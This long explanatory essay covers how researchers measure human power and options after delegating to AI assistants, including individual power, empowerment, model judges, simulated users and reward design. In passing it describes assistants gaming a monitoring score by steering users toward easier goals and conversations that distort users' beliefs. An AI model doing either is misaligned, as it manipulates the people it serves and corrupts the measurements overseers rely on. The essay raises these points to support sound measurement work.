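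Suppose the manager spends a morning looking for a faulty formula, with a 25% chance (an invented figure) of finding it. If she finds it, she spends the afternoon on the repair and succeeds 80% of the time. If she doesn't, she gives up. Working backwards from the end of the day, C is 1 once she has repaired the formula, 0.8γ at midday if she has found the fault, and 0.25 × 0.8 × γ² at the start of the morning. Without a discount (γ = 1), the morning value is 0.2, the figure in the charity table for fixing an error after delegating and losing the assistant. If each half-day of delay reduces the value by 5% (γ = 0.95), it is 0.18.

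Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from a few requirements. C must depend only on how likely each course of events is. It must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and below 1 until the goal is reached, because a goal can become pointless while the person waits. It must also depend only on the values of C in the situations that could come next, and rise smoothly as those values rise. If two situations could lead to the same next situation with the same probability, that possibility must not affect which of the two has the higher C. Several formulas meet these requirements, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest for practical reasons.

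### Combining the goals

Individual power adds up the attainment probabilities after raising each to a power, ζ (zeta), and takes the logarithm of the total:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven more requirements, which narrow it down in stages:

| Requirements | What they imply |
|---|---|
| Only the attainment probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Raising any of them raises power, without sudden jumps. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. | Power depends on a sum with one term for each goal |
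| Moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term grows more than in proportion to C |
| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1 |
| If two parts of life don't affect each other, power over pairs of goals, one from each part, is the sum of the power in each part | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

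For example, someone who can do any of four things with a budget has 2 bits of power over it, and someone who can do either of two things with a website has 1 bit. A person with both abilities can attain any of eight pairs of goals, which is 3 bits.

ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable goals get more weight. Suppose a customer in one café can choose tea or coffee, while a customer in another chooses which of two coins to toss. One coin decides between tea and coffee, and the other between juice and water. The second customer's best chance of getting any particular drink is 50%. If ζ were 1, the sum would be 2 in both cafés, and each customer would have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first customer still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

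Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 as a natural value for ζ, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Suppose there are k goals and exactly one will come about. A person who can choose which one has log₂ k bits. If each goal instead has an equal chance of coming about whatever the person does, they have (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. This symmetry doesn't show how much people value reliability. With ζ = 2, it takes twelve goals with a 30% chance each to outweigh one certain goal, which someone applying for research grants might find far too cautious.

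### The charity manager's individual power

The charity table already sets a time limit for each goal, so the calculation can leave out the discount. With ζ = 2, the invented probabilities give:

| Situation | Sum of C | Sum of C² | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 2.3 | 1.11 | 0.15 bits |
| Built it herself | 6.8 | 5.88 | 2.56 bits |
| Delegated, assistant gone | 4.0 | 2.60 | 1.38 bits |
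| Delegated, assistant still available | 7.1 | 6.39 | 2.68 bits |

If she were certain to attain whichever of the eight goals she tried, she would have 3 bits. Each additional bit doubles the sum of C², which Heitzig and Potham interpret as the effective number of goals a person can attain. Before the task, she is only slightly better off than someone who is certain to attain one goal but can't attain any others.

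The sum of squares ranks the four situations in the same order as the plain sum but makes the loss from delegating look larger. Compared with building the model herself, delegating and then losing the assistant reduces the plain sum by 41% and the sum of squares by 56%. The difference comes from goals that are now unlikely but still possible, such as adding an income source. A 40% chance adds 0.4 to the plain sum but only 0.16 to the sum of squares.

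The extra weight on reliable goals can also hide a loss. Suppose a redesigned spreadsheet raises the manager's chance of changing an assumption from 0.9 to 1.0 when she works alone, but lowers her chance of fixing an error from 0.2 to 0.1. The plain sum stays at 4.0, while her individual power rises from 1.38 to 1.46 bits. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the new design is better, even though the manager is half as likely to fix an error.

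Heitzig and Potham suggest accounting for the risk of losing the assistant by including a chance that the AI system stops working in the model that predicts what happens next. If the manager has a 10% chance of finding the assistant unavailable when she needs it, her probability of attaining each goal is a weighted average of the figures with and without it. Her individual power is then 2.55 bits, almost exactly what she would have if she had built the model herself. At any higher risk, delegating leaves her with less power than building it herself.

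### Allowing for mistakes

Individual power distinguishes the owner of a safe from a stranger who doesn't know the six-digit code, whereas empowerment doesn't, because both people can press the same keys. The owner can open the safe or leave it shut, so the owner's individual power is 1 bit. The stranger can always leave it shut but has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, so the stranger's individual power is practically zero.

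Mistakes also limit how many options are worth offering. Suppose an assistant gives the manager k settings, each serving a different goal, and she is 20 times as likely to pick the setting she wants as any particular wrong one. Her chance of picking correctly is 20 / (20 + k − 1), which falls as k grows.

| Settings | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (ζ = 2) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
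| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.20 bits | 5.32 bits |

The empowerment column is calculated as if the manager could use every setting perfectly, so its values always increase with the size of the menu. Individual power is highest at 19 settings. Heitzig and Potham take this kind of result to mean that an AI system guided by their measure would not overwhelm people with options. But with 19 settings, the manager still picks the wrong one nearly half the time. In their model, the chance of picking correctly from the best menu is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is a half when ζ is 2. For people to use the best payroll menu correctly about nine times in ten, ζ would have to be at least 10.

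Individual power can also reflect the benefit of asking for confirmation. Suppose the manager gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her two answers differ, this rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower the discounted chance slightly, because the extra delay would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

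### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is how much an observer who saw everything that happened would learn about which goal the person was pursuing:

goal revelation = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

Here G is the person's goal, ξ is the sequence of situations that follows, and H is entropy. If the manager is equally likely to have any of eight goals, H(G) is 3 bits. Goal revelation is also 3 bits if the observer can always work out her goal from what happens to the budget, and zero if the same things happen whatever her goal is.

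The three measures form a chain, with one more quantity in the middle:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The lower bound on goal revelation comes from how well an observer can guess the person's goal from the outcome. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, a 90% chance of attaining whichever one they pursue, and no way to attain both. An observer who always guesses the goal that was attained will be right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to 0.47 bits out of 1, so goal revelation must be at least 0.53 bits. If failures look the same for both goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise.

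For N equally likely goals, with c = 2^I / N and I between 0 and log₂ N, the general formula is

floor = c × I + (1 − c) × log₂ [(N − 2^I) / (N − 1)]

The example uses ζ = 1, so I = log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. A higher ζ lowers the floor. The floor approaches its maximum as individual power does.

The other two links hold for simpler reasons. A person's goal can affect what happens only through their actions, so an observer can't learn more about the goal than those actions convey. The information carried by actual behaviour can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum. When the doors work, the four quantities in the chain are 2, 2, 2 and 3.70 bits. When only the switches work and the person keeps trying the doors, they are 0, 0, 0 and 9 bits.

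Unlike empowerment, goal revelation doesn't increase when useless switches are added, but it can be high even when nobody gets what they want. Suppose someone rewires the two-goal example so that pursuing each goal has the result that pursuing the other used to have. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while the chance of attaining either goal falls from 90% to zero. A budget model would have this fault if the button for removing a grant deleted the staffing costs and the button for deleting staffing costs removed the grant.

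Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) describe a simpler version of the problem in *First Contact*. If someone randomly rearranges the keys of an interface that interprets a user's commands, the commands still carry just as much information about what happens next. Their remedy assumes that people learning an interface give less consistent commands when it is unintuitive. Individual power doesn't need that assumption, because it measures whether the person gets the outcome she was pursuing. A real user might also notice that two buttons were swapped and learn to press the other one, in which case her attainment probabilities would recover, as they should. Learning forty rearranged buttons would take her much longer.

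Goal revelation can also be low for two reasons: people with different goals may behave in the same way, or different behaviour may produce the same result. If the manager types "please sort out the budget" whatever her goal, the assistant cannot tell her goals apart, and a better spreadsheet won't help. If she gives precise instructions and always receives the same standard budget, the assistant is at fault. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the uncertainty about a person's goal that remains after observing the result is exactly the sum of the uncertainty from these two sources.

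### How often the scores agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in simulations, to see how much they differ in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight possible actions, each with random chances of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain the goal they were pursuing.

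Across the 50,000 states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation agreed with the floor in 41.8%, and with individual power equally often, because the floor always rises with individual power here. Random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the scores are clearly related. Even when goal revelation and the floor picked different states, their choices were usually close. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the others.

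These conditions made empowerment and individual power likely to agree. Every outcome was somebody's goal, so no outcomes were like the useless switches, and nobody had swapped the wiring. The simulated people also never made mistakes in choosing actions. Even so, a developer choosing among designs would often pick a different one using empowerment than using individual power. Agreement was even lower in larger environments.

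### Estimating a floor from logs

The floor set by individual power depends on what would happen if a person pursued each goal, which a log of their behaviour can't record. It also assumes that attaining one goal rules out attaining another. This isn't true of the manager's goals, since she could change a figure and then explain it to the board.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower limit on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, which allows goals to overlap. It uses two averages from a log that someone has divided into episodes. P is the share of episodes in which the person attains the goal they were pursuing. K is the average number of goals on the list that an episode satisfies, whether or not the person meant to. If the list has N goals, q = K/N is the chance that an episode would satisfy a goal picked at random. The floor is

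goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

Suppose the manager has eight equally common goals and an average episode satisfies 1.6 of them, so q is 0.2. If she built the model herself, her average chance of attaining a goal is 0.85, which gives a floor of 1.41 bits. If she delegated it and the assistant is no longer available, her chance drops to 0.5 and the floor to 0.32 bits.

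The comparison with chance corrects for goals that are easy to attain by accident. If someone replaced half the list with vague goals such as "have a working spreadsheet", q might rise to 0.5. A success rate of 0.85 would then give a floor of only 0.39 bits.

However, the floor can rise when people do worse than chance. With q = 0.2, a success rate of zero gives exactly the same floor as a success rate of one half, 0.32 bits. An observer learns something from a manager who never gets what she wants, because her goal is probably not one of those that came about. Anyone using the floor should therefore report the success rate beside it. The success rate and the chance rate are more informative about what the manager can do than the bits calculated from them.

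The data are easy to process but harder to collect. Logs rarely record what a person was trying to achieve, so somebody has to ask users at the start of an episode or label the goals afterwards. The list of goals has to stay the same throughout, and each episode needs a defined start and end. If the manager tries to remove a grant on Monday and succeeds on Thursday, the log might contain one success or a failure followed by a success, depending on where the episode ends.

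The formula also assumes that every goal is equally common. In practice, most episodes might involve easy goals such as reading the forecast, which would make the success rate look high. A developer could correct this by giving each goal's episodes the same total weight, provided the log contains enough attempts at the rare goals. Ordinary logs record what people achieve with the assistant's help, so to estimate what they could do without it, the developer would have to log what happens when the service is down or run an unassisted test.

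If those problems can be solved, ordinary amounts of data are enough. With 400 independent episodes and a success rate of 0.5, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the chance rate is known, this puts the lower bound between roughly 0.23 and 0.43 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the satisfaction floor to monitor how much power the users of a deployed AI system retain. They warn that it is "a measurement, not a training signal", because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. For example, an assistant could raise the manager's recorded success rate by persuading her to pursue easier goals.

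### Dependence on the list of goals

Like the plain sum, individual power depends on how finely the list divides the goals. Suppose the goal of switching to other software is replaced with four goals, one for each rival program, each with the original goal's probabilities. This raises the manager's individual power before the task from 0.15 to 1.82 bits, but raises her power after delegating and losing the assistant only from 1.38 to 1.52 bits. Delegation therefore increases her power by 1.23 bits under the original list but lowers it by 0.30 bits under the new one.

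Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so nobody has to write a list. This also makes individual power easier to compute, because the calculation no longer goes through the goals one by one. But somebody still has to decide how much detail the states include. If they include the positions of the seven switches, each pattern of switches becomes a goal, and the useless board scores well again.

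Measures that don't use goals also require this choice. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to seek empowerment in a game about gathering resources and surviving. They counted only an agent's influence over the items it carried. If they had included its health, hunger and thirst, a skill that made the agent less healthy could have counted as empowerment.

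A more direct solution is to weight the goals. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal, and an AI system could update these weights as it learns about the person. Weighting would reduce the distortion if the four rival programs shared the weight of the single goal they replaced. It would also give up the requirement that only the attainment probabilities matter, because the manager's score would depend on someone's guess about what she wants. That seems acceptable for estimating what she loses by delegating.

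### Dependence on the model of the person

Estimating the probability that a person attains a goal also requires predicting what they would do if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham sketch one possible model, in which people act partly from habit and partly by choosing among actions, and are more likely, but not certain, to choose better ones. The model can also include people's beliefs about how others will behave and the social norms they follow.

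Errors in an assistant's model of a person can hide much of the loss that the measure is supposed to detect. Suppose an assistant overestimates by 0.2, capped at 1, each of the manager's chances of attaining a goal after she has delegated the budget. Her estimated power without the assistant rises from 1.38 to 1.95 bits, which removes about half of the apparent loss compared with building the budget model herself. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce this kind of "wishful thinking", in which a system's model of people is convenient but inaccurate.

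Research on a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do, offers some evidence of how much errors in a model of behaviour matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very slight errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) showed that such cases exist, but also identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the result is at most proportional to the error in the model. Neither result applies directly to individual power, which requires the opposite inference, from a goal to what a person would do. But errors can still build up over a long task. If the manager gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, she finishes about 60% of her attempts, while a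 model that put her reliability at 99% per step would predict about 90%.

A model may also be unrealistic on purpose. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assumed that people expect the worst from a robot unless it has committed to something better. They chose this assumption to encourage robots to make commitments, and say they did not intend it to be realistic. The assumption may suit that purpose, but a researcher who wants to know whether the manager can edit her budget needs the most accurate prediction available.

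The same paper tested the measure in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from some of the squares. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person and had no information about which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the simulated person behaved as the robot's model predicted, so the test could not show what happens when the model is wrong.

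Researchers can replace the model with success rates measured in unassisted tests, but when ζ = 2 they need more than a group's average. Suppose half of a group of managers fix an error. If every manager has a 50% chance, this goal adds 0.5² = 0.25 to each manager's sum. If half of them always succeed and the rest always fail, it adds 1 for those who succeed and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5. To distinguish these cases, researchers can ask each manager to fix two similar but unrelated errors. If the two attempts don't affect each other, the share of managers who succeed both times estimates the average of C², which is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second.

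## Cheaper estimates from transcripts, model judges and simulated users

Unassisted tests give the most trustworthy attainment probabilities, but nobody can run one after every conversation. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a half-hour test after each one would take 50 million hours a day. Most users would refuse, and the rest would get extra practice from the tests, which would change the skills being measured.

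A developer who wants an estimate for every conversation needs a proxy, an easier measurement used in place of the quantity itself. It could be a feature of the transcript, a language model's score for the transcript, or the performance of a simulated user (a language model playing the part of the person).

### Thinking aloud and asking for the answer

The transcript already exists, so counting things in it takes little work. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked for conversational habits associated with doing well later without the assistant. They used endgame puzzles from Connect Four and Othello, board games in which a computer can work out the best move. Each participant solved one puzzle with a chat assistant available, then solved one (Connect Four) or two (Othello) similar puzzles alone. Language models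 labelled every participant message, for example as thinking aloud or as asking for the solution.

In the exploratory Connect Four study of 139 people, the 79 who made at least two of the three best moves when playing alone had thought aloud in a larger share of their messages than the other 60. The Othello study checked this with 111 new people. Thinking aloud more often was correlated with finishing the unassisted puzzles with more discs (rank correlation +0.36, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.50), while asking for the solution more often was correlated with finishing with fewer (−0.22, 95% interval −0.40 to −0.03).

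Asking for the solution did help while the assistant was available. But people who did better on the assisted Othello puzzle tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), so success on the assisted task would have been a misleading proxy for unassisted performance. One participant sent "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, and averaged 24 discs alone. Another lost the assisted game with 19 discs, complained that the assistant was not helpful, and then tied for the best unassisted score in the study.

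Li and colleagues always gave the assistant the best next move and a picture of the board, so its advice varied in form much more than in quality. The opponent always played the best strategy. The researchers excluded people who called themselves skilled players and admitted only those who could write a competent prompt. The link between thinking aloud and later performance hardly changed when they adjusted for three measures taken before the assistant appeared: whether a person's first move was the best one, how confident the person was in it, and how skilled they thought they were.

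It is still an association, because nobody assigned participants to think aloud. The three measures of skill barely predicted unassisted play even among 100 people who never had the assistant, so adjusting for them could not rule out many other explanations. For example, people who pay close attention to the board may talk about it more and learn more from it.

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a simple count from a log can mislead. The 49 people who asked for AI help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked, but the number of requests did not predict learning in the researchers' model.

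### What a correlation of 0.36 is worth

Suppose that thinking aloud and later performance both follow normal curves, and treat 0.36 as an ordinary correlation. The tenth of conversations with the most thinking aloud are on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected later performance of the people in them is

0.36 × 1.755 ≈ 0.63 standard deviations above average

In the Othello study, that would be about two discs. The interval around the correlation gives a range from 0.35 to 0.88 standard deviations.

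If thinking aloud causes the better performance, an assistant that got everyone to talk as the top tenth do would raise later performance by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly three times the size of the harm in the second fraction experiment. But if thinking aloud is only a sign that a person is attentive, getting other people to do it might achieve nothing.

The proxy is also weak evidence about any one person. Under the same assumptions, about a quarter of the people who score in the top tenth on it would perform below average on their own. Groups are easier to judge. Overall, people who had the assistant did about as well alone as those who never had it, but those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs per game than the group without AI.

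Thinking aloud is also hard to label. In a blind check, the models' labels agreed with a human coder's almost perfectly for requests for a solution but only moderately well for thinking aloud. Some thinking-aloud messages were close to requests for an answer, such as those that named a square and asked whether it was any good. The odds that the assistant would respond to these with the best move were nearly seven times the odds for other kinds of thinking aloud.

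The charity manager's conversation might contain nothing that a proxy of this kind measures. She could send just one message, asking for a budget model and attaching last year's accounts. Playing a similar puzzle a few minutes later is also very different from removing a grant in March.

### Model judges and HumanAgencyBench

A model judge is a language model that scores a conversation against written criteria. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used one to score how well 25 models support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. The benchmark covers six behaviours, each with 500 simulated user messages.

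| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
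| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters and took the most central message from each. o3 then judged the responses. Each response starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault, with a minimum of zero. Under "encourage learning", for instance, a response loses 7 points for giving the final answer and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions.

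To check the judge, 468 people assessed 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between each person and the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as good as one crowdworker at predicting what crowdworkers think on average. But o3 and the crowdworkers were both assessing how supportive a response looked, without information about what a user could do afterwards.

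The newest models in the study, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all now have successors. Scores can change a lot between generations, so these results are a poor guide to current assistants. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. On asking clarifying questions, the four newest models scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older ones scored below 10%.

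"Encourage learning" comes closest to measuring the effect of delegation on options, but its simulated users ask not to be given the answer. An assistant could score well by following that instruction and still teach nothing to a manager who only asks for a budget. Each test also ends after one response, and none of the six behaviours concerns the finished product. A judge could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether the spreadsheet's formulas are unlocked, whether it opens in other software and whether it includes notes on each formula. A model can check these facts much more reliably than it can guess what a user has understood.

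### Model judges on real conversations

Model judges can also score real conversations. Sharma and colleagues applied them to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed the clearly irrelevant ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also checked for circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the assistant or an inability to function without it. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, and Haiku kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

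The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or 76,000 a day if there are 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Signs that distortion had actually happened were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Both of these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never go back and tell it.

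When a problem is this rare, most of the conversations that even an accurate judge flags can be false alarms. If a judge rated 0.076% of all conversations as severe, and wrongly gave that rating to 0.04% of harmless ones, about half of its severe ratings would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

User ratings are a poor substitute for the judge because users gave above-average approval to potentially distorting conversations, including those where they seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. A general-purpose automated score did little better. The researchers used a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, to choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 difficult prompts. This did not change the share of disempowering responses much.

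The judges in this study were not designed to find lost options. The first removed purely technical requests, so it would probably have discarded the charity manager's conversation. The second was given one conversation at a time, so its scores could not reflect whether she managed to edit her budget three months later. The same two-stage method could work with different criteria, but someone would still have to compare the new scores with what users can do.

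### Simulated users who attempt the next task

A simulated user can attempt a task as well as read about it. A developer could give a language model the manager's conversation and spreadsheet, along with a description of her, and ask it to remove the withdrawn grant without the assistant's help. The developer could repeat this for thousands of conversations overnight.

Researchers can also expose the same simulated learner to different actions by a tutor, as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out. Similarly, the same simulated manager could delegate the budget in one run and build it herself in another, a comparison that is impossible with real people. If simulated managers behaved like real ones, this would reveal the share of people who lose an option, which a randomised trial can only put limits on.

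Some comparisons of simulated users with real ones are encouraging. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for mathematics tutoring or document writing. Simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to tell real users of coding assistants from simulated ones. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

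Simulated users can sound like people and still make the assistant's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered more information and complained less. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

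Several human traits that simulated users lack are especially important after delegation.

A language model playing a manager does not get worse at spreadsheets after a simulated year without practice. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, lists long-term memory and spontaneous mistakes among the things that simulated students fail to capture. Designers can add forgetting, but then they decide how much occurs. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the software takes control of a simulated cook at scheduled moments to make it forget a step. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated users a record of which concepts they understand, but rules out forgetting within a session. Neither design can be used to estimate how much a real manager would forget.

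A model told to act like a beginner still has an expert's knowledge. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of real mathematics tutoring sessions and asked them to write the student's next message. When the real student had made an error, a model given a simple prompt made the same error about 2% of the time, while models trained on real students' messages did so 5–8% of the time. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how simulated novices drift towards expertise as the conversation goes on.

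**Effort.** People often put in as little effort as they can. In the customer-service study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers also find simulated students too attentive. Impatience is hard to simulate because it depends on the situation. The simulated users in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) followed a simple rule for when to stop answering questions. The rule did not account for a change in real participants, who answered fewer questions once the assistant had been trained. They may have stopped when they felt they had said enough.

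*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A model wrote the customer's next message at several points in a sample of these conversations. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient made its messages more realistic on average, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant, so it could imitate a customer losing interest but not predict which customers would.

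These differences would all tend to make delegation look less harmful than it is. Suppose real managers have an 80% chance of fixing an error if they built the model and a 20% chance if they delegated it, as in the charity table. A patient simulated manager with an expert's knowledge might succeed 95% of the time in both cases, so the estimate would show no loss.

This bias makes failures much more informative than successes. If a tireless expert cannot remove a grant from the spreadsheet, the manager probably can't either, and the developer has found a badly designed spreadsheet without testing anyone.

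### Checking a proxy against real tests

A developer can correct a biased proxy by giving real unassisted tests to a small random sample of users. The proxy covers every conversation, and the sample shows how far it is off:

estimate = average test result + b × (average proxy score for all users − average proxy score for tested users)

Here b is how much the test result rises, on average, when the proxy score rises by one. Suppose simulated managers can remove the grant in 90% of 50,000 conversations. The developer tests 400 of the real managers, and 62% succeed. The simulated versions of those 400 managers succeed 94% of the time. If b is 0.5, the estimate is 62 + 0.5 × (90 − 94) = 60%. The proxy alone would give 90%.

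With a large pool of untested users, a proxy that has correlation r with the test results reduces the number of tests needed by a fraction r². The arithmetic is the same as for adjusting for a pre-test.

| Correlation between proxy and test | Tests needed to match the precision of 400 tests alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.36 | 348 |
| 0.7 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 76 |

A proxy that worked as well as thinking aloud did in the Othello study would therefore reduce the number of tests needed only from 400 to 348. The correlation of 0.7 that Dou and colleagues found would cut the number by about half, but they measured the correlation with people's ratings of assistants. The correlation with what people can do alone might be much lower.

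Refusals can bias this sample, just as dropouts can bias any unassisted test, so it is worth paying people to take part and comparing the proxy scores of those who accept and those who refuse. If the developer also has a randomly assigned group who build the model themselves, it should calibrate the proxy separately for each group, because a simulated user who never forgets will probably be less accurate for people who delegated. It should also check experienced and inexperienced users separately. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated customers vary less between groups than real ones do.

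A proxy that works for one assistant's users may fail when the developer compares assistants. If a new version begins every reply by asking what the user thinks, its users will think aloud more, whether or not they learn more. The developer should therefore run real tests with several assistants that were not used in the calibration, and check whether the proxy gives the better assistant in each pair the higher score. Guessing would get at least eight out of ten unrelated pairs right only about 5% of the time.

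Lee and colleagues did a check of this kind with 705 conversations between people and assistants. Where people's results clearly differed between two models or two styles of explanation, their simulator's results favored the same one 73–74% of the time. A developer relying on the simulator would therefore choose the wrong one in about a quarter of these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking the ranking by having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area.

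The developer also has to repeat the tests with new users after training an assistant on the proxy, since training can raise the proxy score without improving what people can do. If the success rate fell by three percentage points after training, a sample of 400 tests would probably be too small to detect the drop.

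## Using an estimate to train an assistant

A developer can use an estimate of people's options to judge a finished assistant or to train a better one. Such training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, each response receives a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. An estimate used as the reward has to meet stricter requirements than a measurement in a one-off study.

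A training signal has to take few resources to produce, because training can involve tens of thousands of attempts. It also has to be available during training, which may be long before March, when the charity manager tries to remove a grant. The developer also needs to attribute the signal to particular actions. If the manager fails in March, the cause might be a locked cell, a missing note or a conversation in which the assistant explained nothing, and the failure alone wouldn't show which. The signal also has to stay accurate while training pushes it upwards. A measure may track people's options well until the model finds another way to score highly.

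### The cost of testing real people

Unassisted tests are the most accurate signal available. Liu and colleagues paid their participants $3.40 each. Comparing two assistants with about 390 people per assistant, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, would therefore cost

780 × $3.40 ≈ $2,650

That is a small sum for a company deciding which assistant to release, but it covers sessions of only about 15 minutes. If each person instead worked on a budget for an eight-hour day at $20 an hour, the same comparison would cost about $125,000.

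Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than a single comparison does. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor on 10,000 problems, with eight simulated conversations per problem. One pass through the set takes 80,000 conversations, which would cost $272,000 at $3.40 each if the students were real. Training doesn't need a reliable result from every conversation, since errors average out over many conversations. With real students, though, it would still have to stop after each small batch and wait for them to take their tests.

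### Rewarding a person's influence

One early project did train with real people, which was possible because the task was a short video game. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant to help someone without knowing their goal. They added the person's empowerment to the reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

where c sets how much empowerment counts.

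They first tried this in a gridworld, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. For comparison, another assistant guessed the person's goal from a list. When the person started in the middle of the grid and the list had two goals, including the correct one, the guessing assistant always succeeded, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. When the list left out the true goal, the guessing assistant succeeded in 55% of trials. The empowerment assistant had no list and always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

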